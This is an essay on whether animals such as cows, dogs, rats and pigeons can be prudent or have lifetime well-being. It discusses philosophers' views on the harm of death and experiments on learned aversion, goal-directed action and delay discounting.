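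Velleman thinks the value of a life depends on how its events are related, which adding up well-being would miss even if later stages were given more weight. Suppose a politician spends years out of favor and then becomes happy, either because he wins high office or because he wins the lottery and retires. He could be equally well off at every moment in both cases, but winning office would reward his struggles, while winning the lottery would make them pointless. Similarly, ten bad years of marriage may be followed by a happy marriage to the same person, or by a divorce and an equally happy marriage to someone else. Velleman thinks the bad years harm the life less if they become the foundation of the later happiness. A formula that uses only the amounts and dates of well-being would give both versions of each life the same value.

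Velleman concludes that a person has an interest in being well off at each moment and a separate interest in having a good life, and that she cannot always make up for a loss in one with a gain in the other. He does not treat her momentary interests as a partial view of her good, to be corrected by looking at her whole life. She should ignore what is good for her finances if it is bad for her overall, because she can choose whether to think about her finances. But she cannot choose whether to live in the present, so he thinks that what is good for her now has an authority of its own.

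This leads Velleman to suggest that prudence may be a concern for the value of one's life. On the usual view, as in Parfit's self-interest theory, a prudent person treats all times alike. On Velleman's account, a man could balance present and future pleasures with perfect fairness and still be imprudent, because he never considered what sort of life they would make. It could also be prudent to choose a smaller benefit now over a larger one later if his life would be better for it.

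Velleman offers this as a hypothesis, but if he is right, animals are even further from being capable of prudence than Korsgaard supposed. An ape that gave tomorrow's hunger the same weight as today's would be highly prudent on the usual view, but on Velleman's it would have shown only that it cares about moments other than the present one.

Velleman then considers a cow, which he assumes cannot conceive of itself as an individual that persists through time. The cow therefore cannot care about a sequence of good and bad moments, since it has no idea of itself as the one who goes through them. Velleman adds that nothing can be intrinsically good for a creature unless the creature is at least capable of caring about it, whether or not it actually does. Since the cow cannot care about a week or a year of its life, he concludes that no week or year can be good or bad for it as a whole.

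Velleman argues that we cannot add up the cow's good moments on its behalf, because we would have to decide how much better two good moments are than one, and nothing in the cow's point of view supports any answer. He concludes that the cow's good moments do not add up to anything, "not even to zero". On his view, the cow can be well or badly off at particular times, but it has no lifetime well-being, so a painless death cannot harm it.

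A footnote in the same essay is hard to reconcile with this. Velleman imagines a person whom others keep semiconscious and inactive from birth to death, and he allows that this life would be worth exactly the sum of its moments. Yet such a person may never have been able to conceive of himself as persisting either. Velleman could say that a human being has the capacity even if he never gets to use it, but he would then need to explain why an unused capacity allows the values of separate moments to be added together.

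Velleman and Korsgaard agree that what is good for a creature depends on its point of view, but they disagree about whether that point of view can extend over time if the creature has no idea of time. Velleman thinks the creature must be able to conceive of itself as lasting. Korsgaard thinks it is enough that the creature's past shapes how it experiences the present, as with the dog that has become fearful. On her view, an animal can therefore have a long-term good that it never acts for, while Velleman's view implies that an animal has a long-term good only if it can care about it.

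### Whether moments in a cow's life add up

In *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, Bradley argues that a creature's death is bad for it in just those cases where living on would have given it a higher lifetime well-being. He concludes that death is sometimes bad for a cow, because it sometimes takes away a future with more pleasure than pain. On the additive account he has in mind, a cow needs only good and bad moments to have lifetime well-being.

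Bradley argues against Velleman by imagining two futures for a cow. In one, somebody tortures it constantly until it dies, and in the other it is happy and free. If the value of the cow's moments does not add up over time, neither future is better for it than the other. Bradley thinks this cannot be right, and that we should give up the principle that leads to it.

Velleman has a partial answer, because he allows that one moment can be better for a cow than another. If the two futures are equally long, the happy cow is better off than the tortured cow at every moment, so we can compare them without adding up the moments. We would then have plenty of reason to spare the cow the torture. But the answer fails when each option is better at some times and worse at others. Suppose a vet's injection hurts the cow today but prevents a month of painful illness. Velleman has no way to say that the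 injection is good for the cow on the whole. Farmers and vets make this kind of judgment all the time, and it does not seem arbitrary.

Bradley tries to explain why Velleman's principle is attractive despite leading to this trouble. Some things are good only because their parts are good. A school class's happiness is good because each child's happiness is good, and the class need not be able to care about it. Other things, such as a life in which someone overcomes an early misfortune, may have a value that does not come from their parts. Perhaps a creature does have to be able to contemplate its whole life to benefit from this second kind of value. Bradley can then accept that a cow's life cannot be good as a story and still hold that it is good because of its good moments.

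Korsgaard would object to the comparison with a class. She argues that a good must be good for some creature, and that what is good for me plus what is good for you may be good for nobody. But a cow's moments all belong to the same cow, so her objection to adding goods across creatures does not rule out adding them across times in one creature's life. Bradley's distinction therefore still holds without the comparison, and I see no equally good way for Velleman to deal with the injection.

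Story (2023), in *The Badness of Death for Sociable Cattle*, rejects the claim that death is bad only if it lowers lifetime well-being. Story argues that cattle form relationships that are valuable to them for their own sake, and that death is bad for them partly because it destroys these relationships, even if they were about to end anyway. Similarly, a burglar who breaks your vase at ten o'clock has done something bad for you even if another burglar would have broken it at eleven. A cow can suffer this loss without having the concept of friendship, as long as it is the kind of social animal whose life friendship can enrich.

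### Desires that do not depend on being alive

Other philosophers have argued that death harms a creature only if the creature has the right sort of desire. Christopher Belshaw says it must have what Bernard Williams called a *categorical desire*, which is a desire that is not conditional on being alive. Suppose a woman who is tired of life is in pain. She wants painkillers, but only if she is going to be alive to need them, so her desire gives her no reason to go on living. A mother's desire for her children to do well is categorical, because she wants them to do well whether or not she will be there.

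Bradley sees no reason why cows should lack categorical desires, if they have desires at all. He imagines a cow that is walking toward some grass when a cannonball kills it. The cow wanted the grass unconditionally, not on condition that it was still alive. If anything, a conditional desire seems to require more thought than an unconditional one.

He also denies that a categorical desire is necessary. When the condition on a desire fails, the desire is canceled, as if it had never existed, rather than satisfied or frustrated. Death may cancel a desire that the creature would otherwise have satisfied. On a theory that counts satisfied desires as good, the creature has then lost something. The woman in bed loses nothing because she wants the painkillers only to relieve her pain, and death also ends the pain. But a cow may want to eat grass for its own sake, and dying does not satisfy that desire.

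The philosopher Ruth Cigman sets a higher standard. She holds that death is bad for a creature only if the creature understands that death closes its future forever, or has grasped this idea and rejected it in favor of immortality. Bradley answers that a creature can have a reason to live without understanding that it has one, and that by Cigman's standard death would not be bad for a toddler. He also finds it strange that a false belief could make the difference, since Cigman accepts either belief and at most one of them is true.

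Peter Singer has argued that only those who understand that they exist over time can have preferences about the future, and that they therefore have more to lose by dying. Bradley agrees that this follows if well-being consists in satisfying preferences and if cows have no preferences about the future, but he doubts that cows lack them. A cow that walks up a hill to reach the grass at the top seems to want something it does not yet have. Even if it wants nothing further ahead than that, death also prevents it from forming and satisfying new preferences next month. Singer's argument may show that a cow loses less than a person does, but it does not show that the cow loses nothing.

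Singer also suggests that another dog could replace his family's dog, Max, and have good experiences in Max's place. Korsgaard replies that this treats Max as a mere location for experiences. On that view, people would be replaceable too, since their hopes and memories are only more experiences, and a new person could have similar ones. To explain why death is worse for a person with plans, Singer would have to say that it is bad *for her*. It would then be hard to deny that Max's future was good for Max.

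### How far ahead a cow looks

Velleman and Singer both rely on assumptions about what cows can think. Comstock (2019), in *Bovine Prospection, the Mesocorticolimbic Pathways, and Neuroethics*, argues that cows do have some capacity for prospection, or thinking about the future. He bases much of his case on a YouTube video of a Holstein he calls Betsy. When a boy throws a feed tub in front of a cow two stalls away, Betsy stretches her neck toward the tub but cannot reach it. She unlocks her own stall with her horn, backs out, and unlocks her neighbor's with her tongue. After the neighbor leaves, Betsy does the same for the next cow, then walks into the empty stall and takes the tub. The sequence lasts at least twenty seconds.

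Comstock thinks the stretching could be an automatic response to the sight of food, but Betsy's next actions could not, because she has to stop pushing toward the tub and carry out steps that at first take her away from it. He calls this *intuitive prospection*, in which Betsy looks ahead to a goal and acts to bring it about without telling herself a story about her future. He finds no evidence that cows have *autobiographical prospection*, in which one imagines oneself at a later time and works out how to get there.

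This is weak evidence even for the modest claim, because we don't know how Betsy learned to open the locks. She may have opened one by accident, got extra feed, and then repeated what she had done. As further support, Comstock expects cows to have dopamine pathways like those that serve desire and self-control in humans and rats, but he knows of no brain-imaging studies of cows that have tested this.

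If Comstock is right that cows can look ahead for dozens of seconds, Singer's contrast between creatures with and without preferences about the future becomes a difference of degree. This does not affect Velleman's argument, because Betsy can want the tub without conceiving of herself as an individual who will still exist next year. Comstock himself thinks there is no behavioral evidence that she conceives of herself this way.

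### One cow and ten units of good

The accounts differ most clearly when applied to the same case. Suppose a painless death today would deprive a healthy cow of a future containing 10 units of good, after subtracting any pain in that future.

On a summing account like Bradley's, the cow loses 10 even if it could not have looked forward to any of this, because it would have enjoyed the grass when it got there.

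Jeff McMahan, an American philosopher, would count the loss as smaller. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he argued that the strength of a creature's present interest in a future good depends on how closely its present mind is connected to its mind at that later time. Memories, desires and intentions can all connect the two. He calls an interest measured this way a *time-relative interest*. Suppose we treat connectedness as a number between 0 and 1 and multiply it by the value of the future good, which is cruder than anything McMahan proposes. A cow with a connectedness of 0.3 then has an interest of 0.3 × 10 = 3.

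Connections usually weaken with time, so using a single number for connectedness is a simplification. Suppose that 4 of the 10 units would come this month, when the cow's connectedness is 0.6, and the other 6 much later, when it is 0.1. The interest is then (4 × 0.6) + (6 × 0.1), which is again 3, and most of it comes from the near future. Bradley points out that a cow must have some connectedness, since it does things that take time to complete. McMahan therefore agrees that death is bad for cows, though less bad than for creatures with stronger connections.

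On Velleman's account, the cow has no lifetime loss, because the goods and evils in its future don't add up to a total. This differs from a loss of zero, which would require a total in which they canceled out. Each good moment would still have been good for the cow when it came.

The gap between 10 and 3 comes from McMahan's premise that weak psychological connections make a present interest weaker. Studies of cows could show whether 0.3 is too low, for example by finding that cows remember their companions for years, or that early friendships affect how they behave as adults. But no study could settle whether connectedness should matter at all. To decide that, we have to consider what else the premise implies. A newborn baby also has weak connections with its future, so McMahan's account implies that the baby's present interest in living is weaker than a ten-year-old's. Some people find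 this plausible, and others regard it as a good reason to return to the sum.

Velleman's conclusion depends on one premise about cows and another about value. The first is that a cow cannot conceive of itself as persisting. Evidence could overturn this premise, though the evidence from a few locks and a feed tub is not enough. If the premise were false, the cow might have lifetime well-being, but the loss still need not be 10, because Velleman does not think that even a person's lifetime well-being is the sum of their well-being at each moment. The second premise is that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that lacks the capacity to care about it. We could know everything about the minds of cows and still disagree about this. The best argument against it is that the vet's injection seems good for the cow on the whole, even if the cow can care only about the needle.

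## Learning experiments and models of how desires change order

A vet's injection may be good for a cow overall, but a cow that has felt the needle will probably be harder to catch next time. The pain comes at once, while the month without illness comes later, with nothing to link it to the vet. Animals more often learn lessons that benefit them, as when a dog stops stealing the roast after a few scoldings. Korsgaard distinguished such cases from prudence, but she did not explain how punishment weakens an appetite. Psychologists and computer scientists have a detailed account of how this happens, which makes her distinction easier to check.

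### How punishment lowers the value of an act

Many researchers start from temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. The learner keeps a number for each situation or action it has met. This number is a *cached value*. It sums up how well things have gone from that point on, but keeps no record of what happened. After every step, the learner adjusts the number by this rule:

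new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount factor × value of next state − old value),

or in symbols

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between how the step turned out and what the learner expected from the old value. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap the learner closes each time. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of whatever comes one step later. The reward r can be negative. *On the origin of the reward function* describes a view on which evolution has fixed some rewards, making food positive and burns negative because of their effects on survival, so the animal need not know why food is good for it.

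Suppose a trainer wants a dog to leave bait alone. Eating the bait gives the dog a reward of +1, and one step later the trainer's punishment gives it −2. The learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. Eating the bait starts with a value of 1, because bait has always tasted good, and the state of having just eaten it starts at 0. Leaving the bait has a value of 0, and the dog chooses the action with the higher value.

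On the first trial, the dog eats and gets what it expected, so the value of taking stays at 1. The punishment then lowers the value of having just eaten from 0 to −1. This change affects the value of taking only on the second trial, when it falls to 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × (−1) − 1), which is 0.55.

| Trial | Value of having just eaten, before the trial | Value of taking, after the trial | The same with a discount factor of 0.4 |
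|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 4 | −1.75 | −0.24 | 0.45 |

After the fourth trial, taking is worth less than leaving, so the dog refrains. With a discount factor of 0.4, the value of taking levels off at 1 + 0.4 × (−2), or 0.2. A dog with that discount factor never refrains, even though the undiscounted punishment outweighs the gain from each piece of bait.

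The dog that refrains has acted in line with its interest. But it has stored only two numbers, and neither represents the punishment as a future event. Taking bait that merely tasted slightly unpleasant could also have a value of −0.24, even if no punishment followed. The model also includes no comparison of the punishment with the dog's other needs, and no judgment that it is bad for the dog on the whole. Korsgaard is therefore right that punishment can reorder an animal's desires without any calculation of its best interests.

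If the trainer moves away for good, the dog in the model cannot find out that taking bait is now safe, because it no longer takes any. If it eats some by accident, the value of taking bait drops further, from −0.24 to −0.46, because having just eaten still has a value of −1.875 from the old punishments. The dog needs three safe meals before taking bait is worth more than leaving it. A dog that understood why it had been refraining would go back to the bait as soon as it saw the trainer move away.

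Avoidance can look like foresight because the animal acts before any harm arrives. A dog may learn to jump a barrier when it hears a tone, and so never get the shock that used to follow. Suppose the tone has acquired a value of −1 and the far side of the barrier is worth 0. Jumping then produces a prediction error of 0 − (−1) = +1, which strengthens jumping just as food would. The dog has to fear the tone and find relief on the other side, but it does not have to think about the shock. In experiments that Richard Solomon and his colleagues reported in 1953, dogs kept jumping long after the experimenters had switched off the shock, some for hundreds of trials.

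There is good evidence that brains use something like this rule. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that dopamine cells in monkeys fire much as they would if they signalled prediction errors. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine cells in mice differ in how steeply they discount future rewards, and that a cell's discount factor in one task was correlated with its discount factor in another.

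This complicates the bait example. A cell with a discount factor of 0.9 would eventually assign taking the bait a value of −0.8, and one with a factor of 0.4 would assign it 0.2. A system that could compare the two values could detect that something bad comes later, because the value falls as later events get more weight. A set of cached values can therefore carry information about timing that no single value carries. The recordings don't show that mice use this information to think about what is coming. If mice did, they would be representing a particular future event, which is specific foresight at most.

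### Aversions learned over hours

The trainer punished the dog one step after it ate, but poison may take hours to make an animal ill. The psychologist John Garcia showed that rats can learn from such delayed effects, though only about certain things. In *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, Garcia (1981) recalls that he and Robert Koelling gave thirsty rats a drinking spout that produced either a sweet taste or a clicking light when they licked it. They then shocked the feet of some rats and made others ill with X-rays. The shocked rats came to avoid only the bright, noisy water, and the sick rats only the sweet water.

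In another experiment, Garcia and his colleagues injected a nausea-inducing drug up to half an hour after the sweet drink, and the delay made little difference. A later paper, *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, reports that rats learned to avoid a new taste when the injection came up to 8 hours after it, but not when it came 20 hours after.

The simple rule does not explain this well. If each step lasts a minute and the discount factor is 0.9, a penalty of 2 shrinks to about 0.08 over half an hour (2 × 0.9³⁰). A discount factor much closer to 1 would preserve more of the penalty, but it would not explain why illness makes a rat avoid a taste but not a light. Rats seem to have a memory for recent tastes that illness can act on.

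When a rat falls ill eight hours after tasting something, the learning works backward, from the illness to the remembered taste. The rat doesn't need to look ahead when it next meets the taste, because it no longer likes it, so the delay isn't evidence that the rat looks eight hours ahead. Garcia noticed that such rats gape, retch and rub their chins on the floor. Rats can also learn to use a flavor as a warning of shock, but he thought the flavor then becomes a sign of the shock without becoming nasty. The same kind of learning can make a drink more attractive. Rats short of thiamine, a vitamin, drank more sweet water if an injection of thiamine had followed it, even half an hour later.

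A human case makes the difference from prudence clearer. *Classical Conditioning* retells a story about the psychologist Martin Seligman, who ate steak with béarnaise sauce and was sick that night. The cause turned out to be flu, but the sauce tasted bad to him from then on. His aversion did not depend on his conception of his own interests, which gave him no reason to avoid the sauce.

Learning of this kind can also leave an animal exposed to what harmed it. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* describes early experiments in which Rzóska fed rats a poisoned bait. Rats that had eaten it once refused it afterward, but readily ate the same poison in a different food. We should not read too much into this, since the rats may have been unable to detect the poison. A person who fell ill after eating mushrooms might also blame the wrong ingredient.

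### Rats that know what the lever brings

The behavior described so far requires only that an animal have likes, dislikes and cached values. Psychologists have a standard test for whether it has more. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make it dislike the food while it is away from the lever, and then give it the lever again. If the lever has only a cached value, the rat should press as before, because nothing bad has ever happened after pressing. If the rat knows that the lever brings that food, it should press less.

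Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then used illness to make one group dislike the food they had worked for and the other group dislike the free food. During the test, the lever delivered nothing, so the rats could not learn anything new about pressing. Rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the other group. The two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a general effect of having been ill cannot explain the result.

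These rats had learned separately that the lever delivered this food and that the food was now nasty, and they combined the two. Mice do the same after brief training. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the mice pressed less after spending 45 minutes filling up on the flavor the lever used to deliver than after filling up on a different flavor.

Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions, which depend on the present value of a represented outcome, from habits, which do not. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes the difference as acting with or without the goal in memory. In some experiments, animals that have pressed a lever for a long time keep pressing after the food has lost its value, but this happens less consistently than textbooks often suggest. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control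 of Habitual Action* reports that many studies have found that actions stay sensitive to the value of their outcomes even after extensive training.

Habits may not need cached values. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to respond to sounds and found a dopamine signal in one part of the brain that strengthened whatever response the mouse usually made to a sound, regardless of reward. On its own this signal could not teach a mouse which response led to reward, but it could make an established response more stable. Repetition may have a somewhat similar effect on the woman who saves a tenth of her wages because she always has.

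A rat that passes the devaluation test presses a lever for the sake of the food, and stops when it no longer wants the food. Devaluation experiments are therefore good evidence that animals act for a purpose and do more than react to stimuli. But the purpose is of the local and concrete kind that Korsgaard already allows, since the rat wants the food now and usually gets it within seconds.

### A thirsty rat that does not press

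Rats seem to learn what a drink is worth to them when thirsty by trying it while thirsty. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained 28 rats, in four groups of seven, to press a lever for a flavored drink when they had plenty of water. They then deprived half of the rats of water for 22.5 hours and tested all of them with a lever that delivered nothing. The thirsty rats pressed more than rats with free access to water only if they had previously tried the drink while thirsty.

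The drink was just as good for both thirsty groups. When the lever began to deliver it again, both pressed at similar rates, and faster than the rats that were not thirsty. Before then, the second group had not learned what the drink was worth to a thirsty rat. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine call learning this *incentive learning*. The groups were small and the key result only just reached statistical significance, but earlier experiments had found the same pattern when rats went from full to hungry, from hungry to full, and from thirsty to not thirsty.

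A thirsty person who had never drunk lemonade while thirsty would expect it to help, because she knows that she needs water and that lemonade is mostly water. The rats were very thirsty and knew how to get a drink, but they apparently had to feel its benefit while thirsty before they valued it more. If present thirst cannot make a rat value a drink more without that experience, the thought of future thirst seems unlikely to do so.

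Illness can work in a similar way. Balleine and Dickinson let thirsty rats press for sucrose in one session and then made them ill. The rats pressed less on a later test only if they had tasted the sucrose again in between and found it unpleasant. Robert Rescorla, however, found that pairing a food with illness once was enough, without a second taste. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, suspected that the need for a second taste depended on how close the action was to the food, and tested this with a sequence of two actions.

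Each rat had to pull a chain and then press a lever for sucrose, or do these in the opposite order. Straight after the session, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. Another eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. The next day, the rats injected straight after the session performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, the researchers made all the rats ill straight after the session and let half of them taste the sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but had no effect on the second.

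For a while, the same rat was less willing to take the last step toward the sucrose but as willing as ever to take the first. If it had judged that the sucrose was bad for it, and that judgment had controlled its behavior, it should have become less willing to take either step. Two separate processes seem to have assigned value to the same sucrose. Rats may be capable of such a judgment, but this result shows that none was guiding them here. People can be divided in this way too, as when someone drives to a restaurant and finds on arrival that the smell makes her feel sick.

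Some needs change an animal's desires directly, and the need for salt is the best-known example. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes experiments in which rats learned that a bitter or sour taste went with salt. When the rats were later short of salt for the first time, they sought out and drank liquid with that taste, although it contained no salt and they had not yet tasted salt while short of it. A cached value learned from earlier experience could not have changed so quickly by itself. A direct link between the bodily need and the taste would be enough to explain the change, so the rats would not have to know that salt was good for them.

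### Sheep that choose a remedy

Farm animals provide a case that seems much closer to looking after oneself. In *Self-medication and homeostatic behaviour in herbivores*, Villalba and Provenza (2007) describe a study they published with Shaw in 2006. Lambs became unwell after eating too much grain, or food high in tannins, or food high in oxalic acid. Each illness had its own remedy: sodium bentonite, a clay, for grain, polyethylene glycol for tannins, and dicalcium phosphate for oxalic acid.

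Some lambs received each remedy in time to relieve the illness. Control lambs ate the same foods and remedies, but far enough apart that they did not recover. The researchers then gave the lambs one of the foods and a choice of all three remedies. According to Provenza's (2019) summary, the first group chose the remedy that treated their particular illness, while the control lambs used the remedies the same way whatever they had eaten. The controls rule out an inborn preference, such as a taste for clay after grain, so the first group had learned which remedy went with which illness.

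Other experiments suggest that sheep adjust this behavior quite finely. They took more polyethylene glycol when their food contained more tannin. They also spent more time feeding where it was available, but less once the tannins were gone. By comparison, reports of self-medication in wild animals usually lack a control group.

The lambs acted in their own interest and had more than one remedy to choose from, but we can explain their choice without assuming they had foresight. A lamb that feels the kind of illness grain causes may find bentonite attractive because bentonite has relieved that feeling before. Villalba and Provenza themselves explain diet choice as a feedback loop in which an animal responds to its actual condition rather than an expected one. The lamb wants to eat something that has made it feel better, which is a local desire.

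A better test of foresight would offer the remedies before the illness starts. Suppose a healthy lamb saw grain being brought to the trough and ate bentonite, but neither of the other two remedies. If nobody had ever rewarded it for taking the remedy before eating grain, this would suggest that it was preparing for an illness it did not yet feel.

Some remedies that animals learn to eat are less closely tied to illness. In *Increased Intake and Preference for Tannin-Rich Sainfoin (Onobrychis Viciifolia) Pellets* (2018), lambs with intestinal worms learned to eat more of a feed whose tannins might help against the parasites, but healthy lambs did too. Perhaps all the lambs had got used to the feed. Without the healthy lambs for comparison, the sick ones would have seemed to be treating themselves.

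### Searching ahead

The devaluation test shows that a rat can represent one outcome of one action. A creature that can put several such links together can search ahead. It needs a model of its surroundings, which includes what each action leads to and how likely this is. It then works out the value of an action from the outcomes it expects, instead of looking up a stored number. Researchers call this model-based choice. For each action, the calculation is

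value = sum over possible outcomes of probability × (reward + discount factor × value of the best option from there).

Once a dog of this kind has learned that punishment follows the bait, it works out that taking the bait is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2), or −0.8, and refrains on the next trial. If it thinks the trainer is watching only half the time, taking the bait is worth 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (−2), or 0.1, so it takes it. If it sees the trainer leave for good, taking the bait is worth 1, and the dog can work this out without first eating the bait unpunished. This dog represents the punishment as something that would follow, so the claim that learned restraint needs no thought of the future does not apply to it.

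Some of the most direct evidence that rats search ahead comes from recordings of place cells in the brain's hippocampus. Each place cell tends to fire when the rat is in a certain place, so researchers can work out where the rat is by recording many cells at once. Adam Johnson and David Redish reported in 2007, in *Neural ensembles in CA3 transiently encode paths forward of the animal at a decision point*, that when a rat paused at a fork in a maze, the place these cells represented sometimes swept ahead of it, first down one arm and then down the other. In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found brief sequences of firing in rats about to cross an open arena. The sequences tended to trace a path from the rat's location to a place where it knew there was food, and they predicted where the rat would go, even when it had not made that particular journey before.

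The recordings show which places the cells represented but not what the rats did with that information, so they don't establish that the rats were imagining their options. Gillespie and colleagues recorded sequences of this kind in rats that had to remember which place was currently rewarded (*Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*, 2021). The sequences mostly represented places that had been rewarding before or that the rat had not visited lately. They did not predict the rat's next choice, so they may have served to preserve its memories. This is evidence against treating every such sequence as a plan, but it is less informative about the sweeps at the fork, which occur in a different brain state.

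In *Reward revaluation biases hippocampal replay content away from the preferred outcome*, Carey, Tanaka and van der Meer (2019) had rats choose between food at one end of a maze and water at the other, depriving them of food on some days and water on others. The rats mostly went for what they lacked, but the sequences replayed in the hippocampus tended to represent the other end. If these sequences were previews of what the rat wanted most, they should have tended to represent the end it usually chose.

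Even if the more generous reading is correct and rats do run through their options before they choose, they would still be far from having an overall conception of their good. One reason is that searching ahead doesn't make a creature more patient. A dog with a discount factor of 0.4 can foresee the punishment perfectly well, work out that taking the bait is worth 0.2, and eat it every time. The rat's search in the maze also covers only a few meters and ends at something the rat already wants.

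The formula for model-based choice adds up rewards of every kind across time, and the creature does whatever makes the total largest. This formula can fit an animal's choices even if the animal never works out the total. A dog that has learned about the bait from cached values, for example, may choose exactly as if it had added up the consequences. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the animal has a conception of its overall good. If an animal did work out such a total, over a long enough period and with its future needs counted, and the total moved it to act, it would be hard to deny that it had such a conception, or to object that the total was not abstract enough.

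The experiments with rats also test one or two outcomes at a time, and they give little reason to think that rats value an outcome for a need they do not have yet. A rat that did would sometimes choose water over food when it was hungry but not thirsty, because it would be thirsty tomorrow. In Lopez and Paredes-Olay's experiment, even thirsty rats worked harder for a drink only if they had already tried it while thirsty.

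## Choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later

An animal that knows what a drink or a pellet is worth may still have to decide how long to wait for it. For decades, psychologists have let animals choose between a little food now and more food later. These experiments bear mainly on the part of Korsgaard's argument about calculation, because an animal that chooses well seems to weigh amounts of food against lengths of time. Many researchers also treat waiting as a sign of self-control, so the results can seem to rank species by prudence.

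### The curve that describes waiting

The standard method is the adjusting-delay procedure, developed by the psychologist James Mazur. The experimenter first offers an animal a choice between two pellets and six, both available immediately, and checks that it takes the six. She then lengthens the delay before the six until the animal switches to the two, and shortens it until the animal switches back. She keeps adjusting until the animal chooses each option about half the time, and counts the delay at that point as how long the animal will wait for the six.

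Suter, Radford and Houston (2026), in *Self-control*, list average waits from experiments of this kind. Pigeons waited about 5 seconds, rats about 10 and gorillas 44. Species isn't the only factor. Brown capuchin monkeys waited 22 seconds in one study and 81 in another, although the larger reward was three times the smaller in both.

Mazur found that a simple formula describes such choices well:

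V = A / (1 + kD).

Here V is the present value of a reward, A is its amount, D is the delay, and k is a number that is larger for more impatient animals. Researchers calculate k from an animal's choices. If an animal finds two pellets now and six after 74 seconds equally attractive, then 2 = 6 / (1 + 74k), so k is about 0.027 per second.

The formula gives a hyperbola, which drops steeply at first and then flattens out. To see an odd consequence of this shape, suppose k is 1 per second and a pigeon can have either 2 pellets after t seconds or 4 pellets after t + 4 seconds.

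| Seconds until the 2 pellets (t) | Value of 2 pellets, 2 / (1 + t) | Value of 4 pellets, 4 / (5 + t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The values are equal when 2(5 + t) = 4(1 + t), which gives t = 3. The pigeon prefers the 4 pellets when the 2 are more than three seconds away, and prefers the 2 when they are closer than that. Its preference reverses because time passes, without any new experience or change in its hunger.

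The exponential discounting in the learning models cannot produce this switch. Each extra second of delay multiplies the value of both rewards by the same factor, so the more valuable one stays more valuable. But in *Preference Reversal* (1981), George Ainslie and Richard Herrnstein report that pigeons do switch. All their birds preferred a small reward almost at once to a larger one after 4 seconds. When the experimenters added the same delay to both, every bird came to choose the larger reward on most or all trials.

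*Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices* reports that an exponential curve fitted three monkeys' choices slightly better than a hyperbola in 85 percent of cases.

As with the learning models, a good fit doesn't show that an animal calculates. More direct evidence comes from the brain. In *Single caudate neurons encode temporally discounted value for formulating motivation for action*, monkeys saw one of six cues, each standing for a small or large amount of liquid after a delay of 0, 3.3 or 6.9 seconds. The paper reports that single cells in the caudate nucleus, deep in the brain, carried a value that combined amount with delay. If this counts as calculating, monkeys can calculate. But they only had to compare a small amount of liquid with a large one, while Korsgaard was writing about calculating one's best interests, which would mean comparing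 food with safety, rest and company, including future needs for them.

### Pigeons that commit themselves in advance

Because of preference reversal, an animal might get the larger reward by choosing early and making the choice binding. Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green tested this in *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control* (1972). When their pigeons could have either two seconds of access to grain immediately or four seconds after a four-second wait, they preferred the smaller reward.

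Rachlin and Green then gave the birds an earlier choice between two keys. One key led, after a pause, to the same pair of options. The other led, after an equally long pause, to the larger reward only. When the pause was short, the pigeons pecked the key that kept both options open and then took the smaller reward. When it was long, they tended to peck the key that led only to the larger reward.

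In *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974), Ainslie tested whether pigeons would act in advance to stop themselves from taking a smaller, immediate reward. Pecking a key brought a little food immediately, while holding back brought more food a few seconds later. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95 percent of trials. Ainslie then let them peck a different key beforehand, which kept the key for immediate food from becoming available. Three of the ten birds consistently did so. These three did not peck the earlier key when it had no effect on the later one, so they were not pecking it simply because they liked it.

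These pigeons act like a smoker who leaves her cigarettes at home, but the curve alone is enough to predict what Rachlin and Green found. If we treat seconds of access to grain as pellets, a bird choosing ten seconds ahead compares a value of 0.18 with one of 0.27 and takes the larger. It needs to have learned which key leads to which reward, but it does not have to expect to be tempted or think that giving in would be bad for it.

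It is also unclear which later self the bird would be concerned for. The commitment frustrates the bird ten seconds from now, when the smaller reward becomes available and the bird would rather have it, but benefits the bird four seconds after that. A prudent creature would have some reason to favor one of these later selves, such as that the larger meal is better for it on the whole. A pigeon that follows the curve just favors whichever reward looks better at the time.

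Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, propose that commitment arises because several decision systems in the brain discount the future at different rates. Suppose a pigeon has two systems, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4 per second, and acts on the average of their values. The first system always favors the 4 pellets, and the second always favors the 2. When the 2 pellets are available immediately, their average value is 2, compared with 1.36 for the 4 pellets, so the pigeon chooses the 2. Ten seconds earlier, the second system assigns almost no value to either reward, so the average depends almost entirely on the first system, and the 4 pellets are worth 0.46 compared with 0.35 for the 2. The pigeon would commit itself at that point even though neither system represents the conflict between them.

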